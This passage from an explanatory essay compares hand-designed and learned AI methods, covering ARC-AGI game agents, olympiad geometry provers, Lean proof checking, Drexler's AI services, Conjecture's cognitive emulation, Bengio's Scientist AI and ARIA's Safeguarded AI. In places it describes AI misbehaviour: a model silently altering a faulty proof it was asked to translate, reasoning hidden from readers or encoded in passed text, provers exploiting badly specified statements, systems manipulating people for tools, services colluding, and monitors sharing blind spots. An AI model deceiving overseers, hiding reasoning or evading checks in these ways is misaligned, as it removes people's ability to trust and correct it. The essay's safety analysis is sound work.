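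The version with exact checks ranked first in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. Writing the theory as a program was not enough by itself, since the plain text version beat the plain program version in both settings with the stronger model. A better model or more reasoning often helped more than any of these requirements. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level with 41 percent fewer actions than people needed. The version with checks still scored higher, and it also completed every level at a lower effort setting. The games were public and came out before Sol, so the results are weak evidence of how either version would do on new games.

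Rodionov's agent also chose its own actions. The agent was instructed to run the checks, but the surrounding software did not enforce them, and nothing required the agent to follow the plans its program produced. A person who read the program would see a theory of the game that matched past events, but couldn't be sure the agent had acted on it.

### Chollet's case for program synthesis

Chollet argues that trained networks mostly interpolate between things they have seen, while a search over programs can find an exact rule for something new from very few examples. He favours using trained networks to guide the search for programs rather than returning to blind search. In 2025, he and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

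The history of ARC-AGI supports part of his argument. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on the first version in March 2026, despite having far more training than the models of 2019. Scores rose when systems began to build something new for each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues interpret test-time training as refining a program made of weights, and a model's written reasoning as a program in natural language. They also argue that AI reasoning still depends on how much a model already knows about a subject, and that progress will require separating reasoning from knowledge.

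The strongest evidence against Chollet is that other methods outperformed the systems designed as program synthesizers. Search over hand-written primitives reached about 20 percent on the first version of the ARC benchmark, and the methods that replaced it relied on trained networks with less and less designed around them. Chollet's general claim still holds if weights and chains of reasoning count as "programs", but these lack the readability that made programs attractive for safety, since people can't read the weights and may never see the reasoning. ARC Prize had also expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI systems, but at maximum effort with the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

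ARC Prize does not regard Astra as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Models may also have been trained on similar games. Opus 5 came out after the format was public, and The Decoder reports that it improved much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3.

Astra's behaviour gives Chollet some support. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, and when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to predict patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody designed this division of labour for Astra, but it resembles the one EMPA's designers built by hand. In EMPA, however, the planner's only model of the game is the readable description. Astra can write its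 theory as a program, keep it in private reasoning, or do some of both, so a person who reads only its files will not know what it left out.

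## Olympiad mathematics: symbolic provers and general language models

Hidden reasoning is a problem in a game because a person can't tell what the model will do next. It matters much less in mathematics, where people can check a proof without knowing how the system found it. Researchers have also tried hand-written provers, trained networks and mixtures of the two on the same problems, so the results of these approaches are easy to compare. Many of the problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that sets six problems a year, each worth seven points.

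### A deduction engine that needs new points

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system with two parts. One is a hand-written deduction engine, which starts from the facts in the problem and applies rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one" until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. The engine also solves linear equations about angles, ratios and lengths. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, since the first equation gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d.

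Many proofs need a point that isn't in the problem statement. There are infinitely many possible points, and the engine has no way of choosing one. When the engine can't complete a proof, the other part of AlphaGeometry, a trained language model, proposes a point, and the engine tries again.

Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine works through its rules and does not reach the goal.
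2. The language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now knows that BD = DC. Since AB = AC and both halves share the side AD, triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, so angle ABD equals angle ACD.
4. D lies on BC, so these are also the angles at B and C in the original triangle.

The language model only suggests a point to add to the diagram. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a proof of a false theorem, much like bad guidance in DreamCoder.

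DeepMind trained the model without any human proofs. The team generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. This produced 100 million different theorems. In about 9 million of them, the proof used points that the conclusion did not involve, and the model learned to propose those points. As with Stockfish's first network, a hand-written program supplied the training data.

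AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems. Its symbolic engine solved 14 on its own and 18 with an older set of hand-written rules for adding points. An average gold medallist would solve about 26. The test left out a quarter of the IMO's geometry problems because AlphaGeometry's language could not express them.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the new version solved all 30 problems. On a fuller set of 50 problems from 2000 to 2024, it solved 42, compared with 27 for the original. DeepMind had made the formal language more expressive, the symbolic engine over 300 times faster and the language models stronger. Six of the eight problems it missed could not be stated in its formal language because they involved inequalities or a variable number of points. Most of its remaining failures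 therefore came from limits in the language people had designed rather than from what the network had learned.

### How much did the network contribute?

Trinh and colleagues reported that the best earlier program solved only ten of the 30 problems. It used Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978 and which turns geometry into algebra. For the triangle above, put B at (−b, 0), C at (b, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes 4bx = 0, and the claim that the angles are equal becomes 2xy = 0. Since 2b · 2xy = y · 4bx, the claim follows from the assumption unless b is zero, when B and C coincide and there is no triangle. This proof needs no midpoint. But on hard problems the algebra can fill a computer's memory, and a person learns little from reading it.

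Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retranslated the problems and ran Wu's method on a laptop. It solved 15, all but one of them within five seconds, including two that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without a trained network, which reduced AlphaGeometry's lead over hand-written methods from seven problems to four.

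Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) then replaced the network with a heuristic for choosing points, in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their system, HAGeo, looks for points that lie on a line or circle for no obvious reason, such as a place where three lines cross or a midpoint that happens to fall on a circle. It finds these points from the coordinates of a diagram, adds a random selection of them, and runs a deduction engine like AlphaGeometry's. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 on ordinary processors. Even when the program added points at random, without the heuristic, it solved 25.

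| Method | Trained network? | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | No | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, as rerun by Sinha and colleagues | No | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with older heuristics | No | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
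| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

Much of AlphaGeometry's ability therefore seems to have come from its engine and from trying many points. Its network chose points well, but thousands of random choices did about as well once the engine was fast enough. This is only partly evidence for human knowledge over learning, because HAGeo's hand-written heuristics work by making a large search more efficient, and "The Bitter Lesson" favours search as much as learning.

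We can't tell exactly how much each part contributed. HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than the original AlphaGeometry's and can also prove that two points with different names are the same point. On a new set of 409 problems, HAGeo solved 263 and AlphaGeometry 177, but Duan and colleagues had to reduce AlphaGeometry's search to fit their machine and time limit. HAGeo solved only nine of the 65 hardest problems, even with 8,192 attempts at each.

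Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, which would lower its score to 24. One step assumed without proof that three points lay on a line. They suspect a programming error. Although people had written the engine and could read all its rules, it produced an invalid proof. Duan and colleagues therefore had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

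### General models catch up

DeepMind still used specialised systems at the 2024 IMO. AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which was trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs in the formal language Lean, attempted the other five. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, experts translated those five problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof could not attempt the geometry problem because Lean's library lacked some necessary concepts, such as a triangle's inscribed circle. Together the systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal.

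In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without internet access, code or mathematical software. Three former medallists graded the proofs. An OpenAI researcher said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). OpenAI arranged the test itself, and nobody had independently confirmed the result when it was announced. Google DeepMind has also reached gold-medal level, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722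 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Only five months earlier, Chervonyi and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of their 50 geometry problems. OpenAI's new model solved five problems, including one in geometry that HAGeo proved in less than 20 seconds. The specialised prover still needed much less computation on problems it could handle, but OpenAI's model could also do number theory, and nobody had to translate the problems for it.

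### From contests to research

By 2026, general models were working on problems that mathematicians had not solved. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. In September, it announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations of fluid motion do not always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and verify a formal version, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

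On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. This approach kept little of the problem-specific structure in AlphaGeometry.

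Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had formal proofs in Lean. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs that Lean has not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of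 problems its model failed to solve, because mathematicians can't judge how reliable the model is without them.

OpenAI claimed three more major results on 26 October. One concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Outsiders can't yet assess that claim because the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examines it.

General models have therefore overtaken specialised provers at producing mathematics across a wide range of subjects. But a small program designed by people can still check that mathematics in a way that a large trained network cannot.

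### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write theorems and proofs. Its core, a fairly small program called the kernel, checks that each step follows from fixed rules of logic. The kernel treats a statement as a type (a description of a kind of object) and a proof as an object of that type.

Suppose the theorem is "if A and B are true, then B and A are true". In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of the theorem is a function that takes any such pair and returns it with the two parts swapped. The kernel checks that the result contains a proof of B followed by a proof of A, as "B and A" requires, and accepts the function. If the function returned the pair unchanged, the kernel would reject it, because the result would be a proof of "A and B" instead of "B and A". A research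 proof is much longer, but the kernel checks it in the same way.

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from. A false step fails even if a network with billions of weights that nobody understands wrote the proof after thousands of bad guesses. People therefore have to trust the kernel's code, its rules and the computer it runs on, but not the prover. Experts can study a small kernel closely, and other programmers can write independent checkers for the same rules and compare the results. Lean's tools for finding proofs can be large and faulty without making the result unsafe, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. It would have rejected a step like AlphaGeometry's unproved claim about three points on a line.

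A reader must still check that the author has left no gaps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an assumption as an axiom, but it can show where either has happened. Quartz (2026) reports that the formal proofs of OpenAI's ten August results contained no "sorry".

### What the checker leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone could use them to prove that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they let Lean accept a proof of any claim. This would happen if a translator described a triangle in which AB equals AC and is also shorter than AC.

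This is a small and unusually manageable case of a misspecified objective. A prover that learns only to get proofs accepted may exploit a badly written statement, so someone has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. That can be difficult, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and nobody needs to understand how the prover works.

A valid formal proof also does not guarantee that the written argument accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to translate into Lean a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change and returned a valid formal proof, which Lean accepted.

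The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof also differs from the written one. One estimate in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem can therefore be right even if the paper contains a mistake.

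Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, so no automatic translator can be perfect. People can still check a particular translation carefully.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new, important or properly credited. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them.

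### Fields without exact rules

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this division of labour. Its rules are exact, so a proof with a thousand correct steps is as certain as a proof with one, whereas Cyc's long chains of reasoning were unreliable because its rules were only usually true. No kernel can check whether a patient will recover or a business plan is wise. Engineers can prove theorems about a mathematical model of a bridge, but they need measurements to find out whether the real bridge behaves like the model. Anyone who wants to prove that an AI system's actions in the physical world are safe has the same problem.

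Even within mathematics, people had to do a lot of work before a computer could check anything. Trinh and colleagues listed what another subject would need before it could use AlphaGeometry's method: objects and definitions in a form that a computer can use, a way to generate random problems, an engine to draw conclusions from them, and a way to trace each conclusion back to its premises. They expected difficulties even in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, because its formal versions were still undeveloped.

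The ability to produce answers may spread to other fields more easily than the ability to check them. An OpenAI researcher told The Decoder that the reinforcement learning system behind the 2025 olympiad model also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked how far the olympiad result would carry over to other sciences, but OpenAI had not published enough to tell. If it does carry over, a general model could give impressive answers in medicine or engineering long before anyone could build a checker like Lean for those subjects. The October sign error came to light within a day in mathematics, where everyone agrees on what counts as an error, but a comparable mistake in a treatment plan might go unnoticed until it harmed a patient.

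## Systems assembled from limited parts: AI services, cognitive emulation and Scientist AI

No program can check a treatment plan the way Lean checks a proof, so people who rely on AI in medicine need some other reason to trust it. One approach is to limit what each part of the system does. Networks trained by gradient descent still do the difficult work, but designers decide what each network is for, what information it gets and where its output goes. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed building general AI out of many bounded services. The company Conjecture wants systems that reason in steps a person can follow. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a system that explains the world but does not act in it.

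### General ability without a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that nobody needs to build a single, very capable agent that makes long-term plans and improves itself, the kind of AI that much early writing on AI risk imagined. Drexler calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a task with a definite end, such as translating a document, and uses limited time and resources. A translation service may contain a great deal of knowledge about psychology, history and chemistry, because this helps it translate well, but its task ends when the document is translated.

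The definite end matters because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued, a wide range of long-term goals give an agent reasons to survive, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing its goals. This generalises an argument, which Drexler traces to a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that a program aiming to play the best possible chess has a reason to turn everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that a system with one sentence to translate gains nothing from pursuing such aims, however intelligent it is. They would waste time and computing power, and developers can train the system to avoid waste.

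The services can cover any task because some of them make new services. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule operations. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear, and another looks for existing services that could do the job. Drexler suggests representing every task and service as a long list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds. If nothing suitable exists, a development service trains a new network and tests it. The hospital gets a version that does not learn while it works, so it stays the same as the one that passed the tests. Other services monitor it and collect its mistakes for the next version.

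People design the tasks, the limits and the connections between services. Gradient descent still finds the weights, and Drexler accepts that they may remain opaque. The structure should remove the risk from a single general agent with open-ended goals. It does not stop people from using the services to cause harm or to build such an agent.

Drexler expected this arrangement to compete well because specialisation is efficient. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so people learn them separately. He was sceptical of applying end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole task directly from its final score, to a truly general system. For example, a network that learned only from driving might know too little about children chasing balls, which is more common in playgrounds than on roads.

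Later developments have counted against this part of his argument. Developers found that training one network on a wide range of text gave it many skills at once, and general models overtook specialised provers in mathematics. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had weakened his case that a single general system would be too complex to build, although he still saw no good reason to prefer a single powerful agent.

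Drexler argued more broadly that developers can give a general model a narrow role, and often do. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that systems with several components have become dominant. Results on ARC-AGI are more mixed. Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro raised the model's score at a much higher cost, but a newer general model later did far better. Added structure can improve a given model's performance, but the advantage may not last long.

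### Making a narrow model

A general model with a narrow job still has all its other abilities. To limit those abilities, developers would need a narrow model, which can be surprisingly hard to train. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple puzzle. Each example contained 64 random zeros and ones, plus a few digits identifying the task. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to determine whether a different set of four positions held an odd number of ones. In the one hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together. The input didn't identify which positions mattered for each task.

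None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it within two billion examples. Of the 40 also trained on the easy tasks, 27 learned the hard one, probably because a network can learn the four small answers first and then combine them. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. But where difficult skills depend on simpler ones in this way, developers may have to train a broad model before they can get a narrow one.

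They can then try to cut the broad model down. Michaud and colleagues removed parts of a language model with about a billion weights and retrained the rest on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new network from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. The skill was apparently spread through the network rather than confined to a part that could be kept.

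They did not test what else the smaller language models could still do, so these specialists were not necessarily limited to their specialties. In the puzzle networks, where they did check, a network cut down for one hard task often kept some ability at another. Adding a penalty on groups of weights before cutting removed the unwanted skill. This does not show that the same penalty would reliably remove, say, knowledge of dangerous chemistry from a large language model. For now, a service's limits depend mostly on what information and tools its designers let it use.

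### Reasoning in steps a person can follow

Designers can also limit how much of a problem each component sees. Factored cognition splits a hard question into smaller ones that separate workers, human or AI, can answer without knowing the whole question. If a town is deciding whether to build a bridge, one worker could estimate the traffic, another the cost of steel and another the effect on the ferry. Someone then combines the answers, and anyone who doubts the conclusion can read each one.

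Paul Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called iterated distillation and amplification, as described in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025). A person splits up a question, weak AI assistants answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. Gradient descent then trains a new assistant to give answers of that quality directly. The person repeats the process on harder questions, using several copies of the new assistant. If every question has ten parts, one answer after three rounds is equivalent to combining about 1,000 answers from the original assistants.

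The hope is that the assistants' growing abilities all come from reasoning that a person supervised. But each round of training replaces readable questions and answers with weights that nobody can read, and the new assistant may behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar questions. Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained this way. They attribute this to the cost of having a person split up every task, and they expect the hardest tasks would eventually become too difficult for people to split.

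Conjecture's plan also relies on readable steps. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Conjecture says it aims to build “predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs” (artificial general intelligences). People should know in advance what such a system can't do, even if they can't be sure that it shares their values. According to the explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a successful system would, for example, be “good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess”.

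Neither of the strong chess programs described earlier meets this standard. The DeepMind network that plays without look-ahead outputs ratings without reasons, and Stockfish examines far more positions than any person could. A cognitive emulation might instead identify a weak pawn, suggest two ways to attack it and consider the most likely replies. A human player could follow this reasoning and would have some idea of what mistakes to expect.

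Conjecture's web page, also called *Cognitive Emulation*, describes how to build such systems. Developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly among other components, and connect the components in "AI macros" that automate real workflows. They then automate harder workflows. People design the sequence of steps, but gradient descent still finds the language models that carry out some of them. The structure should remove the risk from powerful reasoning whose limits nobody can predict.

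In 2023, Conjecture said it would share few technical details for now because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. As with MIRI's private programme, this left outsiders with little to test. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that the plan had no connection to other safety research, so it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another thought that being so different was an advantage, since nobody knew how to align AI.

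More generally, the steps a system writes down may not be its real reasoning. A language model might recommend a drug because the drug's name often appears near the name of the disease, then write a plausible explanation based on the patient's symptoms. Designers can reduce this problem by passing only the written text from one component to the next. Later steps then can't depend on hidden reasoning from earlier ones, unless the text secretly encodes it.

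Passing only text between steps can reduce performance, as GPT-6 Astra's lower scores on ARC-AGI-3 with only its visible notes suggest. It also leaves the reasoning within each step hidden.

Drexler agrees that people may not understand a system even if it uses human language. He thinks they need to understand a proposal more than the process that produced it. This is a good answer when people can check the proposal on its own, as Lean can check a proof. It is less helpful for a treatment plan whose worst fault is an omission.

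### The reliability of a long chain

Errors accumulate over a chain of steps, as they do in Cyc's long arguments. A chain of 100 independent steps that are each 99 percent reliable succeeds about 37 percent of the time. For the chain to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step would have to be about 99.99 percent reliable.

Checking between steps can greatly reduce the work needed to get a correct result. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, and checks catch every error. If designers check only the final result and start again whenever it is wrong, they will need about 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps of work. If they check every step and redo only the bad ones, they will need about 101 steps. For a chain of 1,000 steps, the figures are about 23 million and 1,010.

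Most checks are less reliable. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of wrong steps but also rejects 5 percent of correct ones, and that each rejected step gets a fresh attempt. The chance that an attempt is correct and passes is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The chance that it is wrong and passes is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. The chain then succeeds with probability

(0.9405 / 0.9415)^100 ≈ 0.90

If a check takes as much computation as a step, the total is 2/0.9415, or about 2.1, times the computation needed without checks. A second check of the same quality helps only if it catches errors the first one misses.

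| Checks on each step | Chain of 100 steps succeeds (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 1.0 |
| One | 90 | 2.1 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 99 | 3.4 |
| Two, where the second catches half of what the first misses | 95 | 3.4 |
| Two, with the same blind spots | 89 | 3.4 |

Two checks with the same blind spots do slightly worse than one. The second check rejects additional correct steps, and each new attempt at a step may introduce an error that neither check can detect.

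These figures are optimistic because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that each new attempt is independent of the last, but a model that lacks the knowledge for one of the 100 steps may fail at it every time. The second is that the steps add up to the right answer. If nobody included floods when splitting up the bridge question, every answer could pass its check and a flood could still destroy the bridge.

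Dung and Mai make a similar point about safeguards for AI in general. Suppose ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, ten are no better than one. Even if a shared weakness disables all ten in just one case out of 100, the overall failure rate is at least one in 100.

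Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and concluded that the ones needing the fewest resources, which train an ordinary language model on feedback from people or other AI systems, share most of their weaknesses. Christiano's and Bengio's methods had the most distinctive weaknesses, but both required a lot of resources.

### A predictor with no goals

Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to avoid giving AI goals. He and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop it. Dung and Mai describe it as a system with two main parts. The world model produces theories that could explain what the system has observed. The inference machine uses those theories to answer questions and reports how uncertain each answer is. Neither part plans or acts to achieve something in the world.

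Scientist AI should score theories by Bayes' rule, as the game-playing agent EMPA did. But EMPA relied on the single best theory, while Scientist AI should average over all of them. Each theory's weight is its posterior, which is its probability in light of the data:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

This average can matter for safety. Suppose there are two theories about a new drug. The first has a 90 percent probability and implies a 1 percent risk of serious harm, while the second has a 10 percent probability and implies a 50 percent risk. A system that trusts only the more probable theory will report a risk of 1 percent. A system that averages over both will report 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 percent. A hospital that refuses only drugs with a risk above 5 percent would accept the drug based on the first estimate and refuse it based on the second.

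Scientist AI is intended partly as a guardrail of this kind. It would estimate the risk of each action another AI system proposes, so that software could block the dangerous ones. It would give only a probability of harm, whereas the UK's Safeguarded AI programme aims for proofs. Its other main use would be to help with scientific research, including AI safety research.

No computer can list every theory about the world, so the long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch to approximate the posterior and the averages based on it. One possible method uses GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce each candidate in proportion to its weight, so a theory with three times the weight of another should appear three times as often. Reinforcement learning usually trains a network to produce whatever scores highest, so it may never produce the less likely theory about the drug.

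The designers specify which probabilities the system should approximate and keep explanation separate from action. Gradient descent still searches for networks that approximate these probabilities well. The structure should remove the risk that a system deceives people or seeks power to pursue goals of its own.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods and concluded that only Scientist AI avoids the risk that good behaviour in training will fail to carry over to new situations, because it doesn't rely on training a system to behave well. That conclusion seems too generous, since networks that approximate the right probabilities on familiar questions may be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones, where people most need a guardrail. A bad estimate is less serious than a hidden goal, but it can still cause the guardrail to approve a dangerous action.

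Dung and Mai's main objection is that Scientist AI will probably be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong reasons not to use it. They think publicly funded projects might be more willing to accept lower capability. They based these judgements on the design rather than on tests of a working system, so the size of the capability gap is uncertain.

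### How limited parts can become an agent

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program queries the predictor for the available action most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action, gives the predictor the result and repeats the process. The combined system has a goal even though the predictor has none. People have good commercial reasons to write such programs, because the resulting agent can do work that the predictor alone could only describe.

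Dung and Mai add that agency might emerge on its own in a sufficiently capable system. Even a system that could only talk might manipulate people into giving it more tools. Scientist AI could estimate the danger of each step an agent takes, but this helps only if the people running the agent ask for the estimates and act on them.

Services can form an agent in much the same way. One service might find profitable investments, another make the trades, a third write software to make them faster and a fourth decide how to reinvest the profits. Each task ends, but together they form a loop that has no set end. Drexler recognised this danger in 2019 and called for more research on how connected services might start to behave like an agent. He also described how a system trained to maximise the money in an account might bet against a share price, then crash a power grid to make it fall.

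In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes organising AI systems like a well-run institution. Competing models draft plans and criticise each other's drafts. People choose among the plans with advice from AI, specialised systems carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets, and other systems monitor the results. Drexler argues that opposing roles, different training and restricted communication would make it hard for the systems to collude.

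These are good reasons to expect such an arrangement to be safer than one unsupervised agent, but they depend on the components making different mistakes. The cheapest way to build the arrangement is to use copies of one general model as planner, critic and monitor. The copies would have different instructions but many of the same blind spots, so the critic would tend to miss the planner's errors. Developers could instead use models with different training, but they would have to pay for several good ones and test whether the models make different mistakes.

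Drexler also expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, because the stakes are high and speed matters less than in tactical ones. This is plausible for a company planning a factory, but less so in a war or a fast-moving market, where waiting for a person's approval could mean losing to a rival that doesn't wait. An operator under this pressure could remove the approval step without building or training anything new.

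## Safeguarded AI: a proof checker around a powerful model

People are more likely to keep an approval step if a computer can do it in a fraction of a second. Mathematicians already have such a step in Lean, whose kernel can accept or reject a proof without anyone understanding the prover. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to do something similar for AI that runs power grids or supply chains. The model could remain opaque, but nobody would use its results until a small, trusted program had checked a proof that they were safe.

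### What the proof has to establish

A guaranteed safe AI system needs three things besides the AI, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes how reliably the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

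Suppose a company wants a neural network to control an electricity grid. The world model would describe how demand, weather and equipment behave, and the specification might forbid blackouts. The verifier would then check a proof of this claim:

for every starting condition C that the world model allows, P(violation | C) ≤ p

Tests can't establish this, because nobody can try every starting condition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a failure, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that conclusion is too strong, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of passing the same test. The result may also no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

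The design includes a world model because harm happens outside the computer, and a specification that mentions only a network's inputs and outputs can't refer to a blackout or an injury. David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme, gives a sample specification in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It requires a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

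Small risks add up over many decisions. If each decision has at most a one in a million chance of violating the specification, the chance of at least one violation in 100,000 decisions can be as high as 100,000 × 0.000001, or 10 percent. If the decisions are independent, the chance is at most about 9.5 percent.

The world model may also be wrong. Suppose the chance of this is q, and assume the worst case, in which a wrong model always leads to a violation. The total chance of a violation is then at most q + (1 − q)np, where n is the number of decisions and p is the bound on the chance of a violation at each one.

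| Chance that the world model is wrong | Total risk, p = 1 in a million | Total risk, p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.1% |

If the world model has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, tightening the proven bound on the risk of failure from 10 to 0.1 percent lowers the total risk only from 19 to 10.1 percent. If the model instead has a chance of at most ε of going wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues put the chance that a plan with a perfect proof stays safe for n steps at (1 − ε)^n or more. Errors then build up as they do in Cyc's long chains of reasoning.

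### How to prove something about a network

A network that controls a grid can meet infinitely many situations, so the proof must cover them all at once. One method is to find a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that must shrink at every step. Suppose a controller halves a voltage error x every second. The quantity x² then falls to a quarter of its value each second, whatever x was at the start, so every error shrinks towards zero. Nobody could find such a quantity by hand for a complicated system, but a neural network may be able to learn one. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in her version of *Safeguarded AI* that checking the quantity takes much less work than finding it.

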